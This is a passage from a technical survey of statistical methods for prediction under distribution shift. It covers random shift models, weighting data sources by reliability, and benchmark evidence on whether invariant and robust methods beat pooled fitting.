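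The cell data suggest that this problem is common. The causal regularization study approximately classified 417 unseen environments and placed 121 within the set that pooled least squares protects. The chosen $\gamma$ added another 77. The remaining 219, more than half, were outside the guarantee because their shifts were too large or went in other directions.

### Beyond linear formulas and observed environments

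The guarantees above apply to linear formulas, although the inputs may include nonlinear transformations of the original measurements, as in the light-tunnel analysis. One can also train a neural network on the DRIG objective, but the proof does not extend to that case. Yang and colleagues partly address this limitation with a method that allows flexible predictors and does not require several environments.

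They assume that the outcome is a causal function of the inputs plus noise that is independent of that function's value. The causal function's average squared error is then the same whether it predicts a short stay or a long one. A predictor that relies on a consequence of the outcome often lacks this property. To check it, Yang and colleagues create *synthetic environments* by reweighting one dataset according to the predictions, for example by keeping only patients whose predicted stay is below $s$ days. For a predictor $g$ with error $r = Y - g(X)$, their penalty adds up the discrepancies over all thresholds:

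$$T(g) = \int\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r^2\,\mathbf{1}\{g(X)\le s\}\big] - \mathbb{E}[r^2]\,P(g(X)\le s)\Big)^2\,dP_g(s)$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of the predictions. The method minimizes the ordinary risk plus $\lambda T(g)$. This objective also has a worst-case interpretation, but only for changes in how often each predicted value occurs. The interpretation assumes that the outcome still depends on the inputs in the same way, so the penalty does not cover conditional shift. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest combining the penalty with DRIG when several environments are available.

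In a simulation with one cause and one consequence of the outcome, ordinary least squares had an error of 2.86 on data like the training data and between 8.93 and 13.86 after changes to the consequence. With a very large $\lambda$, the new method had an error of about 4.0 in every case. A neural network gained less in a nonlinear simulation. With $\lambda = 5{,}000$, its largest error under three shifts was 2.30, compared with 5.01 without the penalty, but its error without a shift rose from 0.50 to 1.46. The causal function had an error of about 1 throughout.

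On the retinal cells, the penalty reduced the worst-case error from 1.113 to 0.741 using the control cells alone, and adding environments hardly changed this figure. Combining the penalty with DRIG reduced the error further, to 0.721 with one environment and 0.645 with seven. These results again use the tuning constants that did best on the test data, and Yang and colleagues have no rule yet for choosing $\lambda$ from the training data.

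The method also needs data that are not normal. If inputs and outcome are jointly normal, the errors of ordinary least squares are independent of its predictions. The least-squares fit then has zero penalty, so the method returns it for every $\lambda$. Computing the penalty separately at each hospital can help, because a formula then has zero penalty only if its errors are independent of its predictions at every hospital. But for linear formulas and normal data, this requires only that errors and predictions are uncorrelated at each hospital. IRMv1 has the same condition, so the misleading formula with two markers also satisfies it here.

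## Treating differences between environments as random noise

Invariant methods and anchor regression both restrict where shifts can occur. Jeong and Rothenhäusler doubt that real shifts always have so much structure. They point to replication studies, in which research teams follow the same protocol but get somewhat different data because many small unintended deviations affect every part of the distribution. They call such shifts *dense*. A *sparse* shift, such as covariate shift, changes only one part of the system.

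If a shift affects every part of the distribution, no relation is exactly invariant. But if the shift is the sum of many small independent changes, it behaves much like sampling error, and averaging can reduce it.

### The random shift model

Let $P_0$ be the joint distribution of inputs and outcome at the target hospital. The model generates the data of another hospital $k$ in three steps:

1. Cut the space of possible patients into $m$ small cells, each with probability $1/m$ under $P_0$. One cell might hold 70-year-olds with high lactate who stay about six days.
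2. Draw a positive random weight $W_{kj}$ for each cell $j$, independently across cells. Multiply the cell's probability by its weight, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
3. Draw the hospital's $n_k$ patients from the reweighted distribution.

The cells divide patients by outcome as well as by inputs, so six-day stays can become more common relative to three-day stays among patients with the same inputs. This is a conditional shift. The weights of two hospitals may be correlated, for example because the same doctors refer patients to both.

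Now take any function $\phi$ of a patient's record, such as age, or age times length of stay. If the weights have mean 1, the gap between its average at hospital $k$ and at the target is approximately

$$\frac1m\sum_{j}(W_{kj}-1)\big(\phi_j - \mathbb{E}_0[\phi]\big)$$

where $\phi_j$ is the average of $\phi$ within cell $j$. This is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is approximately normal. Jeong and Rothenhäusler prove this for all $K$ hospitals jointly and call the result a *distributional central limit theorem*. Writing $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_k$ for the sample average at hospital $k$,

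$$\sqrt m\,\Big(\hat{\mathbb{E}}_1[\phi]-\mathbb{E}_0[\phi],\;\dots,\;\hat{\mathbb{E}}_K[\phi]-\mathbb{E}_0[\phi]\Big)\;\to\; N\big(0,\ \mathrm{Var}_0(\phi)\,\Sigma\big), \qquad \Sigma_{kl} = \mathrm{Cov}(W_k, W_l)$$

The hospitals' averages scatter around the target's like normal noise, and the choice of $\phi$ affects only the scale of that noise. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the hospitals' deviations from the target vary together, and with ten hospitals it has 55 distinct entries. Because $\Sigma$ is the same for age, lactate and length of stay, an analyst can estimate it from the inputs alone and then apply it to an outcome not yet recorded at the target.

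The theorem assumes samples so large that sampling error is negligible next to the shift. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Data quality or data quantity?*, allow the two to be of similar size. An average at hospital $k$ then has variance

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n_k} + \delta_k^2\Big)\mathrm{Var}_0(\phi), \qquad \delta_k^2 = \frac{\Sigma_{kk}}{m}$$

The *shift variance* $\delta_k^2$ is on the same scale as $1/n_k$, so a shift variance of 0.002 adds as much error as sampling only 500 patients. If the shifts are independent and equally strong, this is the random-effects model from earlier sections, except that a single number now determines $\tau^2$ for every coefficient.

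The model also predicts where the relation between inputs and outcome will shift most. For a group of patients $A$, the shift in the mean outcome has variance $\delta_k^2\,\mathrm{Var}_0(Y\mid A)/P_0(A)$, so it tends to be larger when the group is rarer or its outcomes are noisier. Suppose that $\delta_k^2$ is 0.002, the group makes up a tenth of all patients, and the length of stay within it has variance 4. The group's mean stay then typically shifts by about 0.28 days.

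### Weighting datasets by reliability

An analyst who fits one formula to several sources can give each source $k$ a weight $q_k$ and minimize the weighted average of their losses. Under the model, the expected excess risk at the target is proportional to

$$q^\top\Big(\frac{\Sigma}{m} + \mathrm{diag}\big(\tfrac1{n_1},\dots,\tfrac1{n_K}\big)\Big)\,q$$

The other factor depends on the prediction problem but not on the weights, so the same weights are best for every smooth loss function. If the shifts are independent, each source's weight is inversely proportional to its total variance $1/n_k + \delta_k^2$.

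Suppose source A has 10,000 observations and a shift variance of 0.01, while source B has 500 observations and a shift variance of 0.002. Their total variances are $0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101$ and $0.002 + 0.002 = 0.004$.

| Weighting | Weight on A | Weight on B | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 0.0101 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0.0040 |
| By number of observations | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0092 |
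| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0035 |
| By reliability | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.0029 |

Merging the records weights the sources by size, which here is much worse than using B alone. The reciprocal of the total variance is an *effective sample size*, the number of target observations that would be equally informative. It is about 99 for A and 250 for B, and more data from A could not raise A's above 100.

Correlated shifts reduce the value of extra sources. If a third source C has the same size and shift variance as B, and its shift is independent, the best combination of the three has variance 0.0017. If C shifts exactly as B does, averaging the two reduces sampling error but not their common shift, and the variance is 0.0023.

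To estimate the weights, Jeong and Rothenhäusler choose a list of *test functions* of the inputs, such as mean age or the share of patients with a certain diagnosis. They then find the weights that bring the combined source averages closest to the target's averages. This is an ordinary least-squares problem in which each row is a test function and each column a dataset, so the usual $t$-tests can check whether a dataset's weight differs from zero. Estimates are more precise with more test functions. The standard error of an estimated total variance is about 45% of its value with ten uncorrelated test functions and about 6% with 500.

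### Why not reweight single observations?

The standard way to correct for covariate shift is to weight each source record by a density ratio. If the differences between environments are random, these weights fit noise in the inputs and do not correct the shift in the outcome. In *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026) study this problem for estimating a target's mean outcome from one source with outcomes and a sample of the target's inputs.

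Their estimator fits a regression at the source and averages its predictions over the patients of both hospitals. The source's patients get the weight

$$\alpha = \frac{1/n_t}{1/n_s + \delta^2 + 1/n_t}$$

and the target's $n_t$ patients get the rest. A correction for the regression's average error at the source completes the estimate. With B as the source and 250 target patients, $\alpha$ is one half. This halves the part of the variance that comes from averaging the predictions, compared with using the target's patients alone.

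Jin and Rothenhäusler compare this with weights that make the source's inputs match the target's exactly, in a setting that favours matching because the regression model is correct. The matching estimator is also unbiased, but its variance is never smaller, because it relies on the target's patients alone for the predictions and its unequal weights amplify the noise in the source outcomes. This comparison assumes a purely random shift. If the target actually specializes in older patients, matching removes a bias that pooling would keep.

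### Tissues and states

Jeong and Rothenhäusler checked whether gene-expression data from 450 donors and 44 tissues show the pattern their theorem predicts, treating each tissue as an environment. For 1,000 random pairs of genes, they computed how strongly the two genes' activity varies together in each tissue, then plotted the values from one tissue against those from another. If the model holds, the points should lie along a line when the two tissues have correlated shifts. A straight line explained 71% of the variation for one pair of tissues and only 2% for another.

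They then approximated the brain cortex by a combination of four other tissues, with weights of 0.78 on the frontal cortex, 0.17 on the cerebellum, and 0.05 and 0.00 on two kinds of fat tissue. The squared discrepancy was about half that from equal weights, and the residuals looked normal. The lines are good evidence that a few numbers can summarize how tissues differ across many gene pairs, but weaker evidence that the differences are random, since related tissues would resemble each other for biological reasons too.

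The second study predicts people's income from US census data. The training data come first from California, then increasingly from Puerto Rico, whose economy is very different. Jeong and Rothenhäusler trained boosted trees with equal weights, with density-ratio weights, and with one weight per source. They estimated the source weights from the shares of about 500 occupations in each population.

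With Texas as the target, adding some Puerto Rican data reduced the error of all three methods. As more was added, the error rose again under equal and density-ratio weights but stayed low under source weights. With Washington state as the target, Puerto Rican data increased the error under equal and density-ratio weights from the start, while the source-weighting method gave the data almost no weight. Other target states followed one of these two patterns.

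The differences between California and Puerto Rico are probably not the sum of many small random changes, so the study shows that source weights can work even where the assumption behind them is doubtful. It is also an easy case, because it has only two sources, one of them clearly less suitable for most targets, and uses test functions chosen for their known link to income.

### Valuing a source before collecting it

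Since the weights need only input averages, an analyst can judge a source before paying for its outcomes. Zhang and Rothenhäusler define a *data usefulness coefficient* $\rho^2$ such that adding the source multiplies the excess risk by $1-\rho^2$. In general it is a squared partial correlation, which is low for a source that repeats what the existing data already provide. In the simplest case, with $n_1$ observations from the target and one independent source of effective size $n_{\text{eff}}$,

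$$\rho^2 = \frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n_1 + n_{\text{eff}}}$$

For a hospital with 30 patients of its own, the coefficient is 0.89 for source B and 0.77 for source A, which has twenty times as many records.

The same reasoning shows when to stop buying data from a cheaper source. When the analyst already has $n_2$ observations from that source, one more is worth $1/(\delta^2 n_2 + 1)^2$ of a target observation. If a source observation costs a quarter as much as a target observation and the shift variance is 0.002, the analyst should buy from the source until $n_2$ reaches 500, then spend the rest of the budget on target observations.

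Zhang and Rothenhäusler tested the coefficient by predicting Californian incomes using data on 30 Californians and 1,000 people from one of ten other states. The coefficient ranked New York and New Jersey above Pennsylvania and Ohio, and data from New York and New Jersey did give better predictions. They warn that the method can be unstable in small samples. For learners such as random forests, which the theory does not cover, the coefficient ranked the states well but may not predict the size of the improvement.

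### Shifts over time

Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, treat successive periods as environments and let each cell's weight follow a time series. To predict the next period from the last $K$, they choose the weights $q_k$ that minimize

$$\frac1m\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(W_{T+1}-\sum_{k=1}^K q_k W_{T+1-k}\Big)^2\Big] + \sum_{k=1}^K\frac{q_k^2}{n_{T+1-k}}$$

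The first term penalizes outdated data, and the second penalizes small samples. Three common practices are special cases. If sampling error dominates, it is best to pool all the data. If shifts dominate and a fraction $\rho$ of each period's deviation carries over to the next, the latest period gets a weight of about $\rho$ and all periods share the rest equally. A slightly richer time-series model gives weights that decay exponentially with age.

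In forecasts of next-day volatility for 15 stock indices, the estimated weights beat both equal pooling and using only the last ten weeks. They did no better than the exponential weights already common in finance, which they closely resembled on average. The practical gain was therefore small, but the model helps explain why exponential weighting works. In another test, Jeong and colleagues refitted the last layer of image classifiers trained on old yearbook photographs. This raised accuracy on later photographs for 10 of 11 training methods, though some of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs.

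### Using summaries from the target

Sometimes a target releases only averages, such as mean sales per product. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, start from a formula fitted at the source and use such averages, including averages of the outcome, to estimate which change in the coefficients would reduce the target's risk. They then make a fraction of that change:

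$$\gamma = \frac{1/n_s + \delta^2}{1/n_s + \delta^2 + 1/n_t}$$

With B as the source and summaries of 1,000 target records, $\gamma$ is 0.8. An analyst who ignored the shift would use 0.67 and correct too little.

In US survey data on lead in people's blood, formulas from one survey year had an average squared error of 0.107 when applied to another year at least ten years away. Adjusting them with summaries of 800 records from the target year lowered the error to 0.074, and summaries of ten records lowered it to 0.085. With ten records, taking the full step gave 0.088, and choosing the step without regard to the shift gave 0.106. Adapting the step to the shift therefore matters, though a full step is nearly as good on average.

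### When the shift is systematic

Many differences between hospitals have a cause and a direction, so it may be wrong to treat them as random noise. For example, a hospital that opens a geriatric ward admits older patients than other hospitals every year, and averaging over more cells does not cancel that difference.

Jin and Rothenhäusler respond with a hybrid model. The ratio between the target's and the source's distributions is now a product of two factors, a fixed function of a few inputs, such as age, and the random cell weights. Their estimator reweights records for the first factor and pools for the second. They tested it by carrying results from one site to another in three collections of data:

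- The first consists of replications of ten experiments by 25 laboratories, where systematic differences are unlikely. The pooling estimator's error was up to 40% lower than that of a standard density-ratio method, and its intervals covered the target's estimate far more often.
- The second comes from 13 groups of participants whom the researchers had chosen to be different. The hybrid estimator typically had the lowest error, but pure pooling was almost as accurate.
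- The third is census income by state. Both new estimators were again more accurate than reweighting, but their intervals still missed too often for several states, including California and New York.

The census samples are large, so the width of the intervals depends almost entirely on the estimated shift variance. That estimate comes from the inputs, and the shifts that matter for income may be larger. Jin and Rothenhäusler suggest inflating the shift variance for the outcome as a sensitivity analysis.

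Analysts can partly check the model by plotting the standardized differences between two environments' averages against normal quantiles. Without any shift, the points lie on a line with slope 1. A random shift makes the line steeper but keeps it straight, and a systematic shift bends it or produces outliers. In daily sales data from ten stores, Zhang and Rothenhäusler found roughly straight, steeper lines. In the lead data, some pairs of years showed hardly any shift, while others far apart, such as 1999 and 2017, gave a pronounced S-curve. The summary-based correction still improved predictions for those years, although the theory doesn't guarantee an improvement when the check fails.

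Jin and Rothenhäusler also check inputs individually, flagging any whose standardized difference is too large to be explained by random shift and sampling error together. With 20 inputs, the cutoff is about 3 standard errors. For source B and 250 target patients, that is a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations in mean age, for example. They then treat the flagged inputs as systematically shifted and test the remaining ones again. In simulations, skipping this step and attributing a systematic shift to noise made the intervals much too wide.

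If the target has no recorded outcomes, none of these checks can detect a change that affects only the outcome, such as the reversal between Dresden and Boston in how albumin relates to mortality. Under the random shift model, a shift that barely changes the distribution of albumin would be unlikely to reverse that relation unless the relation was already weak. An analyst can look for such a reversal between two training hospitals by including the outcome in the plot, as the store study did.

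## Do robust and invariant methods beat pooled fitting on real data?

Whether robust and invariant methods are worth the loss in ordinary accuracy depends on which shifts occur in practice. In large comparisons on real data, pooled fitting has been hard to beat, but critics argue that these comparisons contain few of the shifts the other methods guard against. Most of the studies test predictions of categories rather than numbers, so they report accuracy, the percentage of correct predictions.

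### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers in image recognition had proposed dozens of algorithms for unseen environments, but had tested them on different datasets and tuned them in different ways. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms under identical conditions. They were pooled training, group DRO, IRM and six others, four of which try to make image features look alike across environments. The test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image collections, each with several environments. In one collection, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object.

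Each run hid one environment for testing and trained on the rest. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings per algorithm and compared three rules for choosing among them:

- **Held-out training images:** choose the settings with the highest accuracy on a fifth of the images from each training environment.
- **Left-out environment:** leave out one training environment at a time, and choose the settings with the highest average accuracy on the one left out.
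- **Oracle:** choose the settings with the highest accuracy on a sample from the test environment. This isn't possible when the target has no known outcomes, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid way to compare algorithms.

They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in total. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven collections.

| Selection rule | Pooled training | IRM | Group DRO | Best of the nine |
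|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training images | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Left-out environment | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

No algorithm beat pooled training by more than one point under any rule. Pooled training also beat the best published results on the four collections where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the two. They attribute this mainly to a larger network, artificial variations of the training images and careful tuning, and note that rival methods might benefit from the same improvements. The suite later grew to 14 algorithms. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes from the suite that the gains in earlier papers came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

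The averages hide a large difference on Colored MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in red or green. Colour predicts the label well in all three environments, but in one of them the relation is reversed. Under the oracle rule, IRM reached 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for pooled training. On the other six collections, it averaged 1.8 points lower than pooled training. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings from held-out training images, both methods scored about 52% on Colored MNIST. IRM therefore did better under the reversal only when it was tuned with data from the test environment.

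*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports results for each of the three environments separately. Standard algorithms did well in the two ordinary environments and poorly in the reversed one. Adding another ordinary environment left this gap large. Adding a second reversed environment, so that the training data always included a reversed one, brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical accuracy.

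### Causal features in sixteen tables

Tables, unlike images, often have an obvious list of causes. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether models that use only causes of the outcome work better in new environments. They studied 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The tasks include predicting long stays in intensive care and predicting diabetes in racial groups missing from the training data.

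For each task, they sorted the inputs using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called an input *causal* only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The larger *arguably causal* set adds inputs that plausibly affect the outcome, including those that the outcome may also affect. *Anti-causal* inputs are clear consequences of the outcome. The diabetes task has 25 inputs. Four are causal (sex, education, former smoking and marital status), and 17, including these four, are arguably causal. Obesity is only arguably causal because it raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. Six inputs, such as high blood pressure, are anti-causal.

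Nastl and Hardt then trained boosted trees, neural networks and specialized robust and causal methods on each set of inputs. They tuned every method using only data from the training environments. The main analysis used 42,000 models and the robustness checks another 468,000.

In all 16 tasks, models with all the inputs had the highest accuracy, within statistical error, in both the training environments and the new one. The accuracies plotted for the new environment differ by about one percentage point for diabetes and by up to 20 for income. In seven tasks, models with only the causal inputs did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

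Nastl and Hardt also found that models restricted to causal inputs rarely lost less accuracy in a new environment than models using all the inputs. In seven tasks, the causal models lost significantly more. They lost clearly less only for hospital mortality, where they predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In 15 tasks, models using the arguably causal inputs lost about as much accuracy as models using all the inputs.

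Adding consequences of the outcome to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks that included such consequences, even though these should be the least reliable inputs. On their own, they did extremely badly there in two of the five tasks.

Eight tasks had enough training environments to run IRM and related methods, but none of these methods beat standard models trained on the arguably causal inputs. ICP selected any variables as causes in only one of six tasks.

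Mistakes in sorting the inputs could have affected the results, so Nastl and Hardt removed causal inputs one at a time, added single inputs to the arguably causal set, and drew 500 random subsets per task. They found one exception, in predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. Models did better in the new environment without the input that records which skill the question tests. The skill is clearly a cause, so this exception does not support the case for causal predictors.

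The study is strong evidence about what an analyst can achieve with the inputs in real tables, but a weaker test of the theory, which requires the inputs to include all direct causes of the outcome. In the intensive-care task, the causal set has five of 7,491 inputs and surely omits many causes. Nastl and Hardt stress that they dispute how realistic the theory's assumptions are, not the theory itself. In their simulations, causal inputs did best once the shift was strong enough.

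### Newer comparisons

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies for several methods on tasks from the same family, using Nastl and Hardt's sets of inputs. VREx, a relative of IRM, penalizes differences in risk between the training environments.

| Method | Training environments, all inputs | New environments, all inputs | New environments, arguably causal | New environments, causal |
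|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 85.2% | 77.0% | 76.7% | 69.9% |
| Neural network | 83.6% | 73.3% | 73.8% | 69.7% |
| Group DRO | 78.4% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 69.6% |
| IRM | 71.2% | 64.9% | 63.0% | 61.2% |
| VREx | 59.7% | 63.1% | 63.5% | 56.6% |

The two standard methods, both trained on pooled data, do best in new environments, and every method does worst with the narrow causal set. Three of the five methods do slightly better with the arguably causal inputs than with all the inputs, so the case for using every input is weaker here than in the original study. These figures average over five random settings per method, which puts IRM and VREx at a disadvantage because a badly chosen penalty can ruin their accuracy. In 2026 conference slides by Reddy and colleagues, group DRO is again close to pooled training in new environments, with 79.6% accuracy against 80.9% for the neural network,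 and IRM is far behind at 65.5%.

Reddy and colleagues blame hidden common causes that differ between environments. Suppose each extra unit of sedative lengthens a patient's stay by one day at every hospital. Hospitals that give more sedative also have better equipment, which the records don't mention and which shortens stays by two days per unit of the hospital's average dose. If the dose has variance 1 within hospitals and 4 between them, the pooled slope is

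$$\frac{(1+4) - 2\cdot 4}{1+4} = -0.6$$

The pooled fit has the wrong sign for every hospital. In a similar simulation by Reddy and colleagues, IRM, VREx and group DRO also got the sign wrong. Adding the hospital's average dose as an input gives the correct slope of 1. The average can be computed without outcomes, so this also works at a new hospital if equipment and average dose are related in the same way there. Inputs that carry information about the hidden cause can also help, even if they don't affect the outcome themselves.

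This explains why adding non-causal inputs can make predictions more stable, but the direct evidence for this explanation in the real datasets is doubtful. Reddy and colleagues estimate how much the environment reveals about the outcome once the inputs are known. Their estimate is about 2 for seven of eight datasets, but the true value for a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed 1 bit, so something is wrong with the estimates. Nastl and Hardt suggest a simpler explanation. If environments differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best prediction rule in one environment is also the best in the others, and the analyst should approximate it with all available inputs.

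*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) also reports worst-group accuracy on five tabular datasets, because DRO doesn't aim to improve average accuracy. The methods in this comparison have no access to group labels. The three DRO versions guard against different kinds of reweighting of the training records.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
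|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 72.1% | 44.7% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 72.9% | 46.0% |
| DRO, conditional value at risk | 69.1% | 45.6% |
| DRO, chi-squared | 70.0% | 47.8% |
| DRO, Kullback–Leibler | 69.0% | 43.2% |

The best DRO version gains 1.8 points in the worst group over boosted trees but loses 2.9 points on average. It beats boosted trees in the worst group on only three of the five datasets. Knowing the groups can make a much larger difference. On the census data where group DRO reached 56% in the worst group, Konti and colleagues found that DRO without group labels reached only 3%.

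### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that image classifiers that are more accurate on data like their training data are usually also more accurate on shifted data. This pattern, called *accuracy on the line*, held for many network designs and training-set sizes, and for several kinds of images, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. It was weaker for some artificial image distortions and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals.

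Many researchers concluded that unstable correlations rarely do harm in practice, because a model that relied on them should gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it on shifted data, which is the opposite of the pattern. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are at fault, because most test environments contain no shift that would make models less accurate for relying on unstable correlations. They call such a benchmark *misspecified* because it can't measure the robustness it is supposed to measure.

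An earlier workshop paper from the same research, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that a test is useful only if the non-causal correlations reverse in the test environment or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. The infection example shows why a milder change is not enough. The table compares three formulas that put weights of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 on the blood marker and the remaining weight on the bacterial dose. The training hospitals have an average marker noise variance of 1.25. In the last column, the marker falls as the infection gets worse, with the same noise variance.

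| Weight on the marker | Risk in training | Risk at noise variance 2 | Risk at noise variance 20 | Risk with the marker reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 1.44 | 1.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 3.56 | 2.80 |

At a noise variance of 2, the marker is less reliable than in training, but the formulas still rank in the same order. The invariant formula would therefore come last in a benchmark with only such hospitals. At a noise variance of 20, or if the marker reverses, the ranking is the opposite.

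According to Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, accuracy on the line, the pattern in which models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on shifted data, disappears when a test environment meets the condition. Researchers can therefore check a dataset by training many different models and measuring each one's accuracy on both kinds of data. If the two accuracies rise together, the dataset does not meet the condition.

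Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues applied the check to DomainBed and WILDS, and most of the leading datasets failed. However, Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that they found harmful correlations in CivilComments, a collection of two million online comments that models classify as toxic or not. Colored MNIST meets the condition by construction when its reversed environment is the target. To find more such datasets, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

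Stanford HAI also describes a medical case from 2019. A model learned to recognize collapsed lungs in X-rays, but many patients with this condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also turn the correlation negative, so a causal predictor need not win on every dataset that passes the check. Selecting datasets that pass also doesn't measure how common harmful shifts are. Well-specified datasets may be scarce because such shifts are rare, or because the people who collect benchmarks seldom record them.

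### Failing subsets inside a benchmark

A dataset can fail the check as a whole and still contain many cases where unstable correlations do harm. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such cases with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same training environments.
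2. Record each model's accuracy on held-out training data, and whether it classifies each example in the test environment correctly.
3. For a chosen subset size, find the test examples for which accuracy on the subset correlates most negatively with accuracy on familiar data.
4. Measure that correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Camelyon appears twice, with a different hospital as the test environment each time.

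| Dataset | Task | Test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | Tumour or normal | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | Objects in photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | Tumour or normal | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | Animals in wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
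| PACS | Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all test patients and −0.60 in the selected subset. Random subsets had a strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected examples are not just the hardest ones. The correlation was still negative, though weaker, when the search and the final measurement used different families of networks.

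Pretrained models that connect images with text did not show this pattern. Their accuracies on familiar data and on the selected subsets rose together (correlations of 0.62 to 1.00). Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues caution against calling these models robust, because the models may have been trained on both sets of images or on neither.

These results show that a model can have high average accuracy and still do worse for many patients, but the correlation doesn't measure how much worse. The losses could be small. If a model loses one point of accuracy on the 55,000 selected X-rays, it needs to gain only about 3.3 points on the other 16,433 to break even overall, and any larger gain raises its average.

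The subsets are also artificial, because the search chose them by how models performed on them, and no hospital admits only these patients. A subset is more worrying if it matches a recognizable group, but the evidence that these do is modest. A category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all test X-rays. In the image collections without medical records, automatic descriptions of the subsets did not give consistent results.

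### Common shifts and rare reversals

The comparisons that favour pooling mostly involve shifts such as those between survey populations or photo collections. For targets like these, an analyst who cares about average accuracy should start with a well-tuned pooled model that uses all the available inputs. This advice holds even if the misspecification argument is right, because a benchmark can be a poor test of robustness and still be a fair sample of ordinary targets.

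The same comparisons provide little evidence about rare, severe shifts. The clearest gains for robust methods come from data where researchers created or selected such shifts, including the Waterbirds images and the hardest gene-suppression experiments. In the light tunnel, the gains in finding causes were small. Severe differences also occur without an experiment, as between California and Puerto Rico, but weighting the sources was enough in that case.

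How often reversals happen therefore matters as much as how harmful they are. Suppose a share $p$ of new hospitals has a reversed marker, and the rest resemble the training hospitals. Using the risks from the infection example, the formula with weight 0.4 has a lower average risk than the one with weight 0.2 if

$$0.56(1-p) + 2.80\,p < 0.69(1-p) + 1.65\,p$$

which holds when $p$ is below about 10%. Between 10% and 32%, the weight of 0.2 is the best of the three, and above 32% the invariant formula is. An analyst who minimizes worst-case risk would choose the invariant formula however rare reversals are, as long as they are possible.

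To settle the dispute, researchers would need to measure error in the worst environment on data with documented reversals. Nastl and Hardt suggest two medical tasks where earlier research found causal methods promising: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the record system. Data from Dresden and Boston, where albumin has opposite relations to mortality, could provide another test.

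Such a study must choose every method's settings without using outcomes from the target, because the DomainBed results show that IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST depended on using those outcomes. It should also test each method with and without a reversal among the training environments, because training data in which a relation always holds provide little evidence that it can reverse. Finally, it needs a second sample of targets that were not selected for their reversals. The selected targets would show how much protection helps when a reversal occurs, and the unselected ones would provide an estimate of $p$.

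## What a few labelled observations from the target change

Suppose the eleventh hospital has recorded outcomes for its first few dozen patients. That is too few to fit a reliable regression, but it may be enough to show which of several regressions already fitted elsewhere suits the hospital. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out how many patients this takes. Their learner has a large source sample, a small labelled target sample and a list of candidate sets of inputs that might be invariant. It fits one regression per candidate set to the source data, then uses the target sample to choose among them.

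### Four inputs and one hidden shift

Their example predicts skin cancer, $Y$, from two causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two symptoms, $X_3$ and $X_4$:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon,\qquad X_3 = Y + \eta_3,\qquad X_4 = Y + \eta_4$$

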